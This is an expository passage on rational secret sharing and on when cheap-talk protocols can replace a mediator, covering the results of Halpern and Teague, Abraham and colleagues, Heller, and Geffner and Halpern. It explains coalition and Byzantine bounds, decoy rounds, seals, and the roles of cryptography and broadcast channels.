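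Halpern and Teague found a related problem even when agents can withhold their shares but not falsify them. Each agent wants most to learn the secret, and after that wants as few others as possible to learn it. Suppose any three of five shares reveal the secret and the agents send their shares simultaneously. Sending its own share never helps an agent learn the secret. If exactly two others send theirs, the agent can already work out the secret, and sending its own share would only let those two work it out too. So withholding its share never leaves an agent worse off and sometimes leaves it better off.

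All five sending is still a Nash equilibrium, because a single silent agent changes nothing. But Halpern and Teague doubt that rational agents would use a strategy that is never better than silence and sometimes worse. Once they rule out such strategies, nobody sends anything in the last round. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. They prove that under these preferences, no protocol that has a known maximum length and lets even one agent learn the secret survives this elimination. They compare the argument to the one for defecting throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of repetitions.

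### Hiding the round that counts

The remedy is to hide which round is the last until it is over. Halpern and Teague proposed such a randomised protocol for three or more agents, but it needed the dealer to keep issuing new shares and protected only against agents who deviated alone. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues extended the idea to coalitions and let the agents do the dealer's work after the dealer had issued shares once.

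For the secret-bit game, the agents can encode the bit as 1 or 2, which leaves 0 free to mean "nothing yet". Let f be the quadratic that hides the secret. In each round the agents jointly create, as shares, a hidden switch c, which is 1 with probability a and otherwise 0, and a random quadratic g whose value at 0 is 0. They compute shares of c × f + g and exchange them. If c is 1, the shares reveal the secret and everyone stops. If c is 0, they reveal 0 and everyone starts another round. An agent stops talking if the shares don't fit or one is missing, and the others stop too when they notice its silence.

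All the agents supply random bits to set the switch. If each supplies three bits and they combine them by exclusive or, the result is a random number from 0 to 7. The agents can agree that the round is real if the number is below 4, which makes a equal to 1/2. They do the comparison on shares of the number, so none of them sees the number itself. Two deviators who pool their shares learn nothing about it, because whatever the value at 0, some quadratic with that value passes through their two points.

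A coalition that wants to cheat must therefore do so without knowing whether the round is real. With probability a it is, and the deviators get at most 2. With probability 1 − a it is a decoy, and the deviators have given themselves away before learning anything, so they average at most −1/2. Cheating therefore pays each of them at most

2a − (1 − a)/2,

which is less than 1 if a is under 0.6. With a = 1/2, cheating pays at most 0.75, and an honest conversation lasts two rounds on average. The bound is a cautious one. Agents who name 0 after a real round are right half the time, so cheating in such a round really averages 1.5, and any a under 0.75 would be low enough.

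This reasoning assumes that the agents send their shares simultaneously. A deviator that could read the others' shares before choosing its own message would know whether the round was real and could behave honestly in every decoy. Halpern and Teague call this kind of assumption critical to their protocol.

The right value of a also depends on the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues derive the condition

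a ≤ (uₐₗₗ − uₙₒₙₑ) / (m − uₙₒₙₑ),

where uₐₗₗ is what an agent gets if all learn the secret, uₙₒₙₑ is what it gets if none do, and m is the most it could possibly get. Suppose the designer has misjudged the game, and an agent that is right while others are wrong gets 4 instead of 2. A punished deviator that guesses 1 now averages 1/2, so a must be at most 1/7 and the conversation takes at least seven rounds on average. If the prize is 5, the deviator averages 1 by guessing, which is as much as it gets from the agreement. Naming 0 is then no punishment at all, and no choice of a will help.

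To keep the conversation short, Abraham and colleagues add a check to each share, using a method of Rabin and Ben-Or. Suppose agent 1 is to send the share v to agent 2. Agent 1 also gets a random number y, and agent 2 gets numbers b and c such that c = b × v + y. When agent 1 sends v and y, agent 2 checks that the equation holds. To pass off a false share, agent 1 would have to change y to match, which requires guessing b. With arithmetic that wraps around at 101, the guess succeeds one time in 101.

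With seals, five agents can usually correct the lies of two, since they can discard the shares that fail the check and the three honest ones are enough. They still need decoys and a punishment for an exact equilibrium, because an agent has nothing to lose by lying in a round that is certain to be real. If the others catch the lie, they learn the secret anyway and everyone gets 1, and if they miss it, the liar gets 2. A liar therefore gets about 1.01 on average, compared with 1 for an honest agent. If half the rounds are decoys, a lie is likely to trigger the punishment before the liar has learned anything, and the liar gets at most about 0.27 on average. Agents that would ignore a gain of 0.01 could do without the decoys, provided they had a broadcast channel.

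Seals also make the length of the conversation independent of the payoffs. If an agent gets a payoff of 4 for being the only one who is right, the agents can still make half the rounds real, as long as a false share goes undetected less than one time in 13. They can ensure this by using larger numbers. Without seals, they would have to talk for at least seven rounds on average.

### Why the conversation can have no fixed limit

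With a = 1/2, the chance that the agents are still talking after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. They may need more rounds than any limit set in advance. Abraham and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. When n is more than 2k but at most 3k, there are games with a punishment strategy in which no protocol of fixed maximum length can replace the mediator.

Their proof starts with three agents and one deviator, playing for the same payoffs as before. Suppose some protocol always ends within a fixed number of rounds, and everyone always names the right bit. Then there is an earliest round, b, by the end of which all three agents know the bit, however the random choices turn out. Just before round b, one of them, say agent 1, may still be unsure. Everything agent 1 has seen fits both a situation X, in which the bit is 0, and a situation Y, in which the bit is 1. A situation includes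 the shares all three agents hold and the messages they have received.

Imagine that from round b on, agent 2 behaves as it would in X and agent 3 behaves as it would in Y, whatever the truth is. Agent 1 then has the same evidence in both situations, so it cannot be certain to name the right bit in both. Suppose that it sometimes gets X wrong. In X, agent 2 is simply being honest, and only agent 3 is pretending. Agent 3 can therefore mislead agent 1 all by itself. (If agent 1 sometimes gets Y wrong instead, agent 2 can do the same.)

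Agent 3 loses nothing by doing this. The messages it receives in round b depend only on earlier rounds, when it was still honest, and by assumption they are enough for it to learn the bit. So it always names the bit correctly and gets at least 1. With some probability agent 1 is wrong and agent 3 gets 2, so agent 3's average is above 1. The others cannot deter it with any threat, because it doesn't deviate until the round in which it is sure to learn the bit.

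For larger groups, the proof divides the agents into three teams of at most k members and has each of the three original agents simulate one team. If a fixed-length protocol worked for the large group, it would also work for the three agents, which contradicts the earlier result that they have no such protocol. Five agents with k = 2 can form teams of one, two and two. Seven agents with k = 2 cannot be divided this way, because one team would have at least three members and the protocol only has to resist coalitions of up to two.

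The theorem is about exact equilibrium, and the protocol can be given a fixed maximum length if a tiny gain from cheating is tolerated. Suppose five agents play the hidden-round protocol with a = 1/2, but agree that if the first 19 rounds are all decoys, round 20 will be real. The only profitable plan is to stay honest until round 20 and cheat there. The conversation gets that far about once in 500,000 times, and cheating then gains at most 1, so the expected gain is at most about two millionths. The shortened protocol is therefore an ε-implementation, meaning that deviators can gain at most a small amount ε. But the agents must also trust each other to ignore that gain. If each expects the rest to cheat in round 20, it does better to cheat in round 19. By Halpern and Teague's argument, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, and cooperation fails from the start.

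### Heller's protocol

In separate work, the economist Heller (2010) claims in *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* to have a protocol that withstands any coalition of fewer than half the players. He says it can turn "a large set of correlated equilibria" into Nash equilibria of the game with cheap talk. The claim covers only correlated equilibria that are already immune to joint deviations by coalitions, and not all of those. Abraham and colleagues describe the result as extending Ben-Porath's from single deviators to coalitions, so the set is presumably limited to equilibria for which the players have a punishment. Heller also argues that no protocol can in general resist half the players.

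Abraham and colleagues criticised an early version of Heller's paper, which had circulated since 2005. In a footnote to the version of their own paper presented in 2008, they state that his protocol "suffers from problems similar to those of Ben-Porath". The proof that ruled out Ben-Porath's protocol doesn't apply to Heller's, which has no fixed maximum length. Abraham and colleagues don't explain what the problems are, so their charge is hard to assess. Perhaps they mean that at some point in Heller's protocol, too, a deviator has already learned all it needs and no longer fears the punishment.

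A second disagreement is about how the talk ends. Heller assumes that all players know when the conversation is over and then act at the same time, so nobody can go on talking after somebody else has acted. Game theorists usually assume this, but Abraham and colleagues think the assumption is very strong and couldn't be put into practice, and they do without it.

The article published in 2010 cites the 2006 paper by Abraham and colleagues, but not the 2008 paper whose footnote raised the objection. Heller may still have repaired the protocol.

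Abraham and colleagues have their own theorem covering minorities, so that claim doesn't depend on Heller. If n > 2k and the agents have a punishment strategy that works against any k of them, cheap talk can replace the mediator exactly. The average length of the conversation depends on the complexity of the mediator's calculation, but not on the payoffs. Their theorem is also broader than Heller's claim about correlated equilibria, since it applies to games in which the mediator first collects private information. It allows for t Byzantine agents as well, if n > 2k + 3t. Tolerating a Byzantine agent requires more agents than tolerating a rational deviator because no threat can be relied on to deter it, so the others have to be able to correct its false shares.

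The proof is not fully worked out, even though the result is central. The 2008 paper takes this part of the theorem from the 2006 paper, where Abraham and colleagues work out the secret-sharing protocol in detail but only sketch how to extend it to coalitions that include Byzantine agents. For rational deviators alone, they provide all the main ingredients: computation on shares, seals that expose false shares, and a real round that nobody can recognise in advance.

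## Why does the guarantee stop at half?

Suppose four agents want protection against any coalition of two, and they hide a recommendation with Shamir's scheme. If two shares reveal the recommendation, a coalition of two can read it. If it takes three shares, the coalition can't read it alone, but neither can the two honest agents, so the coalition can withhold it from them by staying silent.

The coalition can also change the secret without the honest agents noticing. Take the secret 4 and the quadratic 4 + 5x + 2x², with arithmetic that wraps around at 7. The four shares are 4, 1, 2 and 0. If agents 3 and 4 send 4 and 6 instead, all four shares fit 6 + 2x + 3x², and the honest agents recover 6 as the secret. A third honest agent would have detected the lie, because its share would not have fitted. With seals, the two honest agents could detect the lie too, but their two shares don't determine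 the secret. The agents also can't compute on the shares, since multiplication takes 2k + 1 agents, or five when k = 2.

These weaknesses are specific to one scheme, but without cryptography, no protocol can replace the mediator for every agreement once half the agents collude.

### Merging the agents into two halves

Suppose a protocol protected four agents against collusion by any two of them. Agents 1 and 2 form one half, and agents 3 and 4 form the other. The agents in either half could collude and pool everything they know, so the protocol has to withstand collusion by either half. We can therefore treat each half as a single agent. Messages inside a half become part of that agent's own calculations, and messages between the halves form a transcript that both can read.

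Each half makes its own random choices, so these start out independent, and talking doesn't change that. When the first half sends a message, the second half can rule out every random choice that would have led to a different message. It learns nothing about how the remaining choices relate to its own. Its reply depends only on its own random choices and the messages so far, so the reply narrows down its own choices in the same way. After any number of messages, each half has a list of choices that fit the transcript, and any choice on one list can go with any choice on the other. If r and s are the two halves' random choices and h is the transcript,

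Pr(r, s | h) = Pr(r | h) × Pr(s | h).

Each half works out its action from the transcript and its own random choices. The two actions are therefore also independent given the transcript, so the halves can coordinate only through the transcript.

The four cards in Chicken require more than that, because the drivers never both dare, yet a driver that hears "yield" doesn't know whether the other will dare. Suppose the drivers try to produce the same draw by talking. If each of them might still dare after some transcript, they will sometimes both dare, because their choices are independent. To match the cards, at least one driver must therefore be certain to yield after every transcript, and the other driver can work this out.

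The argument assumes that the two halves start with no shared secrets. A dealer could remove this assumption by giving them matching random numbers in advance, but the dealer would then be doing part of the mediator's job. The argument also assumes that each half can work out everything the transcript implies, however long that takes. Cryptography removes this second assumption.

### Dealing cards without a dealer

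The impossibility first appeared in *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979), which took up the computer scientist Robert Floyd's question of whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game of poker over the telephone. The proof uses a deck of three cards, X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob must get one card each, the cards must differ, and neither player may learn anything about the other's card except that it differs from their own.

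Fix the messages that Alice and Bob exchange in some deal, and list the cards that Alice could hold after exactly those messages.

- If the list has one card, Bob can work out Alice's card.
- If it has all three, Bob can't safely hold any card, because Alice might have the same one.
- So it must have exactly two, and by the same reasoning so must Bob's list.

Two lists of two cards from a deck of three must share a card, say Z. Some random choices by Alice fit the messages and give her Z, and some by Bob fit the same messages and give him Z. If both make those choices, they exchange the same messages and both end up with Z, so a fair deal is impossible.

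Shamir and colleagues then present a protocol that deals the cards by encrypting them. They leave the contradiction for the reader to resolve, but hint that each player could work out the other's hand if breaking the code didn't take an enormous amount of computation.

A third person can make a fair card deal possible without cryptography. Carol can privately send Alice and Bob separate but related messages, which gives them correlated secrets they couldn't create by talking only to each other. Bárány and Füredi found a method for larger groups that lets players draw new cards during the game without learning anything about the other hands or the rest of the deck. But if Carol shares what she knows with Alice, Bob again faces a single opponent.

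### What two drivers can reach by talking

In the two-driver version of Chicken, each driver can use the transcript to calculate how likely the other is to yield. In equilibrium, each must best respond to that probability, so the drivers play a Nash equilibrium of Chicken after any transcript. The conversation can only determine which one they play, as a public lottery would.

Such a lottery can give the drivers a total of at most 28/3, so if their payoffs are equal, each can expect at most 14/3. They can get that without talking, by randomising independently. With the mediator's four cards, each would expect 21/4, which is 7/12 of a point more.

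Talk does help in games where a public lottery is enough. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) studies two players who can send messages simultaneously. A recommendation to one player is linked to a recommendation to the other if the two can occur together, and these links sort the recommendations into connected clusters. The paper shows that the players can draw their recommendations by talking, and keep their own private, exactly when the two recommendations are independent within each cluster.

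The four cards fail this test. "Row dares" connects to "column yields", "column yields" to "row yields", and "row yields" to "column dares", so all the instructions are in one cluster. Each driver hears "dare" a quarter of the time. If their instructions were independent, both would hear it one time in sixteen, but they never do. Tossing a coin to decide which driver dares passes the test. It produces two clusters with one pair of instructions in each, and a driver's own instruction reveals the result of the toss. To toss the coin, both drivers send a random bit at the same moment and combine the bits by exclusive or. If one of them sends nothing, the other uses its own bit.

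If the two drivers have to take turns talking, Wang and colleagues prove that they can securely make only independent draws, because one of them can always bias a joint coin toss. The proof builds on an earlier result for conversations of limited length, and they state without giving the argument that it extends to unlimited ones.

Wang and colleagues also ask whether this standard of security is too strict, since rational players cheat only when they benefit. Under a weaker standard that rules out only profitable cheating, players can sample from many more distributions in some games. But the payoffs available under the strict standard dominate those available under the weaker one.

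### Why threats, broadcasts and small tolerances don't help

Heller had shown that no protocol can in general resist collusion by half the players. But his proof, like the one about cards, assumes that the players finish talking before they decide. Abraham and colleagues consider this reasonable only for conversations of fixed length, so they prove the bound without it.

Their proof starts with two players, Alice and Bob, in a version of Chicken with different payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. The mediator picks among the three outcomes where at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, which gives each player 8/3 (about 2.67) on average. Without the mediator, the best equal payoff is 2.5, from a coin toss over who dares.

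Suppose a conversation could replace this mediator. After every transcript, at least one player is certain to yield, as in the original Chicken. Both players yield a third of the time, and in at least half of those cases one particular player, say Bob, can predict that the other, Alice, will yield. Bob can follow the protocol throughout the conversation, then dare whenever he can tell that Alice will yield. When both would otherwise have yielded, this gets him 4 instead of 3, so he gains at least 1/6 on average.

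If the conversation has no fixed limit, Bob may not know whether Alice has finished. He picks a round by which both of them would almost certainly have acted, keeps sending the prescribed messages until then, and then acts. He loses a little in the rare cases where Alice has not yet acted, but if he picks a late enough round, he can still gain at least 1/10.

The game has a punishment strategy, since daring leaves the other player with at most 1. Alice never gets to use it, because Bob sends only honest messages and deviates only in his final action, after he has learned what he needs. In the secret-bit game with five agents, two deviators had to send false shares, which risked exposing them before they had learned anything.

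A broadcast channel makes no difference either. It stops a sender from telling two honest agents different things. But when the coalition is one half of the group, the honest agents are all in the other half, and the proof already assumes they can compare every message they receive. Broadcasts between the halves are part of the transcript.

Agents that would ignore a small gain from cheating can't rely on talk either. Abraham and colleagues show that in their game no protocol can keep this gain below 1/10. For any other tolerance ε, multiplying all the payoffs by 10ε makes the gain at least ε, so no single tolerance works for all games. This scaling leaves the gain at about 4% of what the mediator would provide.

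For the original Chicken, the smallest possible gain is easy to calculate if the drivers act simultaneously after talking. Let x and y be the probabilities, given the transcript, that the row and column drivers yield. Their total payoff is 9x + 9y − 6xy. Let G be the sum of what each could gain by switching alone to its best action. Then, whatever x and y are,

9x + 9y − 6xy ≤ 28/3 + (5/2) × G.

When x and y are both at least 2/3, for example, G is 6xy − 2x − 2y, and the right side exceeds the left by 21(x − 2/3)(y − 2/3), which is never negative. The other cases are similar. To match the mediator's total of 10.5, the drivers need G to average at least 7/15, so at least one of them can gain 7/30 (about 0.23) by cheating. This bound holds even if the drivers are allowed an occasional crash, and however long they talk. By contrast, five agents facing two deviators could keep the gain to about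 two millionths by agreeing on a limit of 20 rounds.

### From two agents to larger groups

Adding two bystanders to Chicken doesn't prove the limit for four agents. The two drivers would gain by both yielding even with a mediator, so cheap talk can't be the cause when the agreement fails.

Abraham and colleagues instead give each driver's role to a group of agents. The mediator sends every agent shares with seals, and the shares that a group's members hand in determine the group's action. A coalition that includes everyone in a group can override that group's action by unanimously naming another. Any other coalition can only try to forge shares, and the risk of being caught makes this unprofitable. A coalition that controls a whole group has no reason to override the mediator's instruction, because it knows no more than a single driver would, but without the mediator it can use the transcript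 as Bob did.

For coalitions of up to k among n agents, each of the two groups has n − k members, and the remaining 2k − n agents can join either group. With four agents and k = 2, the groups are the two halves. With five agents and k = 3, each group has two members, and the fifth agent can join either one to form a coalition of three. The same proof therefore covers coalitions of half the agents or more.

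### Agreements that talk can still protect

Abraham and colleagues stress that their lower bounds are existential, meaning that when half the agents can collude, there is some game with an agreement that a mediator could sustain and talk could not. Agents can still sustain many other agreements without a mediator. For example, if each agent's agreed action is certain and nobody has private information, the agents have nothing to draw at random or keep secret, so they don't need to talk.

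Talk can even protect some agreements that involve secrets. In Moreno and Wooders's pennies game, agents 1 and 2 need a shared coin flip that their opponent, agent 3, can't see. If they have a private channel, they can generate the flip by exchanging random bits. Agent 1 could reveal the result to agent 3, but agent 1 loses whenever agent 3 wins, so they can't both gain. So the agreement is safe without a mediator, even though two of the three agents may collude.

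The bound also depends on counting every deviation that benefits a coalition's members, even if they would then betray one another. Geffner and Tennenholtz avoid the bound by using their semi-strong standard and adding actions to the game.

### Why one more honest agent can matter

The general guarantee covers coalitions of fewer than half the agents if a punishment strategy exists. The largest coalition it covers therefore grows by one member for every two agents added.

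| Number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coalition covered | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two agents have no guarantee, which is why the drivers in Chicken can't replace their mediator. A group of four that fears a coalition of two can protect itself by adding a fifth agent that won't join the coalition. Any split of the five into two sides puts at least three agents on one side, and the protocol doesn't have to withstand a coalition that large. In the example with false shares, agents 3 and 4 sent values that fitted a quadratic with the secret 6. On that quadratic a fifth agent's share would be 0, but its true share is 2, so the honest agents would know somebody had lied.

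Adding a sixth agent doesn't let the group withstand a larger coalition, and that agent may be willing to collude. The fifth agent helps only if it stays honest, because if it joins two colluders, the coalition has three of the five agents.

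## Which assumptions raise or lower the number of deviators tolerated?

The limit of half the agents assumes private channels and a punishment strategy. Without the punishment strategy, it falls to a third. With cryptography and an agreed list of public keys, talk can replace the mediator even if all the agents but one collude, as long as the agents will pass up a small gain from cheating.

Abraham and colleagues prove a bound for each set of assumptions, counting k rational deviators and t Byzantine agents separately. In the table, c is the depth of the mediator's calculation, which is the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

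| Agents needed | Further assumptions | Result | Length of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | None | Exact | Proportional to c, with a fixed limit |
| n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | Proportional to c on average, with no fixed limit |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast channel | Within ε | Proportional to c |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography, punishment strategy | Within ε | Average grows with c and depends on the payoffs |
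| n > k + t | Cryptography, PKI | Within ε | Average grows with c and 1/ε and depends on the payoffs |

Every row assumes private channels, messages that arrive in regular rounds, and an agreement that is already (k,t)-robust with the mediator. The punishment must work against any k + t agents. For seven agents, the largest coalitions covered are:

| Assumptions | No Byzantine agents | One Byzantine agent | Two Byzantine agents |
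|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Punishment | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Broadcast | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptography and punishment | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cryptography and PKI | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The most helpful assumption depends on whether the group must guard against only rational colluders or also Byzantine agents. Against rational colluders alone, cryptography with a punishment tolerates twice as many deviators as a broadcast channel does. If two of the seven agents may be Byzantine, the broadcast channel is better. Tolerating six deviators is also less useful than it seems, because few agreements are safe from six agents out of seven even with a mediator.

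### Why the first limit is a third

The first limit comes from Byzantine agreement, a problem in distributed computing. Each agent starts with a bit, and the honest agents must all settle on the same bit. If the honest agents all started with the same bit, they must settle on that one.

Abraham and colleagues turn the problem into a game, which is simplest with three agents. Each agent receives a random bit, then either cooperates by naming a bit or becomes a spoiler. The group succeeds if at least two agents cooperate and name the same bit, unless they both started with the other bit. If the group succeeds, cooperators who named that bit get 1 and everyone else gets 0. If it fails, spoilers get 16 and cooperators get 0.

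A mediator can collect the three bits and announce the majority. Two cooperators then succeed whatever the third agent does, so the third gains nothing by spoiling. The mediator only ensures that everyone hears the same answer, and it does this without making a random draw or keeping secrets.

With private channels alone, a spoiler can prevent this. Suppose agent 1 has a 0, agent 3 has a 1, and agent 2 claims to have a 0 when talking to agent 1 and a 1 when talking to agent 3. Agent 1 counts two 0s and agent 3 counts two 1s, so they name different bits. They could compare what agent 2 told them, but agent 1 wouldn't know whether agent 2 had lied or agent 3 was misreporting what agent 2 said.

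Further conversation doesn't solve this. The proof, adapted from a 1986 argument, uses six hypothetical agents in a circle, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1′, 2′, 3′. Agents 1′, 2′ and 3′ are copies of agents 1, 2 and 3. The originals start with 0 and the copies with 1. Each agent follows the protocol and treats its two neighbours as the other members of a group of three.

- Agents 2 and 3 both have a 0. They could see exactly the same messages in a real group of three in which agent 1 was a spoiler simulating the other four. So they must name 0.
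- Agents 1′ and 2′ both have a 1. They could see the same messages in a real group in which agent 3 was the spoiler, so they must name 1.
- Agents 3 and 1′ could see the same messages in a real group in which agent 2 was the spoiler, so they must name the same bit. But agent 3 names 0 and agent 1′ names 1.

No protocol can meet all three requirements, so at least one of the three agents can sometimes spoil the result. Abraham and colleagues put the chance of this at 1/6 or more when the bits are random. That agent's expected payoff is then at least 16/6 (about 2.67) from spoiling, compared with 1 from cooperating, so assuming that agents ignore small gains doesn't solve the problem.

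As in the proof about fixed-length conversations, the result extends to any group that can be divided into three teams, here of at most k + t members each, which is possible whenever n is at most 3k + 3t. Rational and Byzantine agents count equally in this bound because a rational deviator that nobody can deter does as much harm as a Byzantine one.

### What a threat buys

The spoiler game has no punishment strategy, since any failure rewards the spoiler. In another version, the cooperators can also punish, which gives everyone a payoff of −1. This can deter spoilers, but only if the designer knows how much spoilers stand to gain.

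Abraham and colleagues prove that when n is at most 3k + 3t, every protocol with a finite average length sometimes fails. Suppose a successful spoiler wins 2M, and a protocol fails once in 1,000 attempts when a certain coalition interferes. If M is more than 2,000, the prize averages over 4 per attempt. Even if the spoilers lose 1 in each of the other 999 attempts, they average more than 3, compared with 1 for cooperating. So no single protocol of this kind is safe for all values of M. The proof again uses a circle, but a much longer one, because agents who notice a lie can now respond by punishing. Agents in the middle of the row of 1s usually decide before any information about the 0s can reach them.

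When payoffs are known and the agents can punish deviation, tolerating each rational deviator raises the number of agents required by two instead of three. Each Byzantine agent still raises it by three, because the agents can't punish every false share. If they did, a single Byzantine agent could trigger the punishment whenever it liked.

Suppose one of six agents may be a rational deviator and another may be Byzantine. The secret lies on a quadratic, so the two learn nothing by pooling their shares. The agents have to accept any quadratic that fits at least five of the six shares, and punish only if none does. A rival quadratic can fit the two false shares and at most two honest ones, four in total, so the agents never accept it. With five agents, they would have to accept any quadratic that fits four shares, and a rival can fit four. In general, with k rational deviators and t Byzantine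 agents, a rival polynomial fits at most 2(k + t) shares and the agents accept any polynomial that fits at least n − t. They therefore need n − t > 2(k + t), or n > 2k + 3t.

For the group of five, even an ε-implementation is impossible in general. Abraham and colleagues show this using another form of Byzantine agreement with two faulty agents, one that may do anything and one that is deterred by the risk of detection.

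### What a broadcast channel buys

With a broadcast channel, the three agents in the spoiler game can announce their bits and take the majority. The spoiler can still lie, but both cooperators hear the same lie, so they succeed.

If the agreement involves secrets, the agents also need the seals described earlier to reject false shares. Revealing a secret then takes more than k + t honest shares, so n − (k + t) must exceed k + t, which means n > 2k + 2t. The agents don't need a punishment or knowledge of the payoffs to run the protocol, and the length of the conversation depends only on the mediator's calculation.

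The result isn't exact, because a liar may guess a seal. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether an exact version exists.

The agents don't need a physical broadcast channel if they can simulate one with a probability of failure as small as they like. One way is to hold a trusted preparatory phase in which everyone can broadcast, and use cryptography afterwards. Another is to set up "pseudo-signatures", which serve as signatures but don't rely on hard computational problems. Both require preparation, so strangers who meet for a single transaction may not be able to use either.

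### What cryptography buys

Cryptography lifts the limit of half because agents can no longer work out everything the messages imply. Abraham and colleagues use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver reads one. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver read, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

Two drivers can use it to multiply hidden bits. Suppose the row driver has a bit r and the column driver has a bit s. The row driver picks a random bit m and offers m as the first message and the exclusive or of m and r as the second. The column driver reads the first if s is 0 and the second if s is 1. It gets the opposite of m if r and s are both 1, and m otherwise. The exclusive or of m and the bit the column driver read is therefore r × s, but neither driver knows the product.

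In Chicken, r × s is the column driver's instruction, so neither driver should know r or s either. They can split each bit in two, so that r is the exclusive or of r₁ and r₂, and s is the exclusive or of s₁ and s₂. The row driver holds r₁ and s₁, and the column driver holds r₂ and s₂. The product is the exclusive or of r₁s₁, r₁s₂, r₂s₁ and r₂s₂. Each driver calculates one of these terms alone, and they use an oblivious transfer for each of the other two. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's method extends this to any number of agents. Everyone holds a share of every secret, so even n − 1 agents together learn nothing. This protection fails if the coalition can break the cryptography, which may depend on how much compute its members can pool.

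The last step is harder because each driver needs the other's share to read its own instruction, and whoever receives a share first can refuse to send one back. *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk* (Lepinski, Micali and colleagues, 2004) cites a 1986 result by Cleve which implies that cryptography alone can't fully solve this. Unless a majority is honest, a group can't even compute the exclusive or of its members' secret bits both securely and fairly.

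Agents can limit the advantage by revealing the result gradually. Abraham and colleagues call a protocol ε-fair if, whenever one agent knows the mediator's value with probability p, the others know it with probability at least p − ε. For example, if each step raises an agent's probability of knowing the value by one percentage point, the agents need 100 steps to be certain. They need smaller steps when more is at stake, so the conversation's length depends on the payoffs as well as on ε.

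If the agents have a punishment strategy, they can instead hide the real round among decoy rounds, and the protocol's average length no longer depends on ε. It still depends on the payoffs. Half the group can withhold the secret in the real round, so the more they would gain by doing so, the more decoy rounds the protocol needs.

Abraham and colleagues prove that these delays are unavoidable in general when half or more of the agents may deviate, even with cryptography and broadcast channels. Their proof implies that the two-player protocols Urbano and Vila published in 2002 and 2004, whose length doesn't depend on the payoffs, can't be correct in general.

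### What an agreed list of keys buys

Encryption alone doesn't stop a spoiler like the one in the circle, because the spoiler only simulates agents that follow the protocol and never has to break a code. If the real agents have no agreed list of public keys, the spoiler can invent keys for the simulated ones.

A PKI prevents this. Suppose agent 2 is the spoiler and wants agent 3 to believe that agent 1 started with a 0. Agent 2 now has to produce messages with agent 1's signature, but only the real agent 1, which started with a 1, can sign them.

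The fourth row of the table needs no PKI because the agents can create one themselves if n is more than k + 3t. The introduction of Abraham and colleagues' paper suggests that the agents can do this without a punishment, and that a punishment only shortens the conversation. But the theorem itself requires a punishment, and the spoiler game supports that requirement. The game has three agents, one rational deviator and no Byzantine agents, so n is 3 and k + 3t is only 1. It has no punishment, though, and the spoiler succeeds however good the encryption is.

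Even with a punishment, a group that is too small can't agree on the keys. To tolerate one rational deviator and one Byzantine agent, four agents must start with a public-key infrastructure, while five can create their own.

With a PKI, the group needs only one honest agent, but that agent may be unable to punish the others. Suppose seven agents want protection against five rational deviators and one Byzantine agent. A punishment would then have to work against six agents. But because the agreement must already be 1-immune, those six could respond to the honest agent's punishment by pooling their information, working out what the mediator would have recommended, and doing at least as well as before. In general, no punishment of the required strength exists when n is at most k + 2t. In that case, the agents must reveal the result gradually, however long that takes.

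### When messages can be late

In a conversation with regular rounds, an agent that sends nothing has visibly deviated, but if messages can take any length of time, a silent agent may just have a slow connection. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* models the delays as the choices of a scheduler, which must deliver every message eventually but may do so in any order. The agreement has to be an equilibrium whatever the scheduler does, since there is usually no good way to assign probabilities to delays. The bounds on the number of deviators are stricter than they are with regular rounds.

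| Agents needed | Further assumptions | Coalition covered, 7 agents, t = 0 | Coalition covered, 7 agents, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | None | 1 | 0 |
| n > 3k + 3t | Small error, payoffs within a known range | 2 | 1 |
| n > 3k + 4t | Punishment, known payoffs | 2 | 0 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Small error, stronger punishment, known payoffs | 3 | 1 |

The punishment in the last row must work against 2k + 2t agents, twice as many as may deviate. For seven agents to resist a coalition of three this way, any single agent must be able to make all six others worse off than under the agreement, which is probably possible in few games.

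The first row can be explained by the agents' need to finish without hearing from k + t of them, who may be deviators that never speak. But the silent agents may instead be honest ones whose messages are late, and then all the deviators are among the remaining n − (k + t). The rule for conversations in rounds requires this remaining group to have more than 3(k + t) agents, so n must be more than 4(k + t).

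*Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that an exact implementation can't do better in general. Its main example has four agents, one of whom may deviate. Each holds a 0 or a 1, and they want to compute the majority, with ties going to 1. The scheduler delays agent 4, so the others have to finish without it.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 hold 1, 0 and 1 in one conversation and 0, 1 and 1 in another. Everyone is honest in both, and the result is 1 each time. A secure protocol reveals nothing beyond the result, so the messages between agents 1 and 2 can be identical in the two conversations, as Geffner and Halpern show.

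Now suppose all the agents hold 0. Agent 3 talks to agent 1 as in the second conversation and to agent 2 as in the first. For some random choices, everything agent 1 sees fits the second conversation and everything agent 2 sees fits the first, so both announce 1. The correct answer is 0, because agent 3 could have changed only its own bit. The attack may succeed only rarely, but an exact protocol can't allow it to succeed with any positive probability. This is why accepting a small error reduces the number of agents needed.

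Canetti used a similar four-agent example in his 1996 thesis, but his proof had a gap, which he acknowledged to Geffner and Halpern. In game theory, unlike in cryptography, a protocol that computes the right result and then publishes everyone's secrets can still count as an implementation, as long as nobody's payoff depends on secrecy. Geffner and Halpern therefore had to design a game that rewards deviators for learning more than they should. Agents who want privacy for its own sake must likewise make sure that the payoffs reflect it.

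For agreements with a punishment strategy, they left open whether 3k + 4t is the true limit.

### What happens if the talk never ends

Delays can also leave an agent waiting forever. If a deviator never sends the last share that the others need, they can't tell that it will never arrive, so they may never act. The game must still assign them an action, or their payoffs are undefined.

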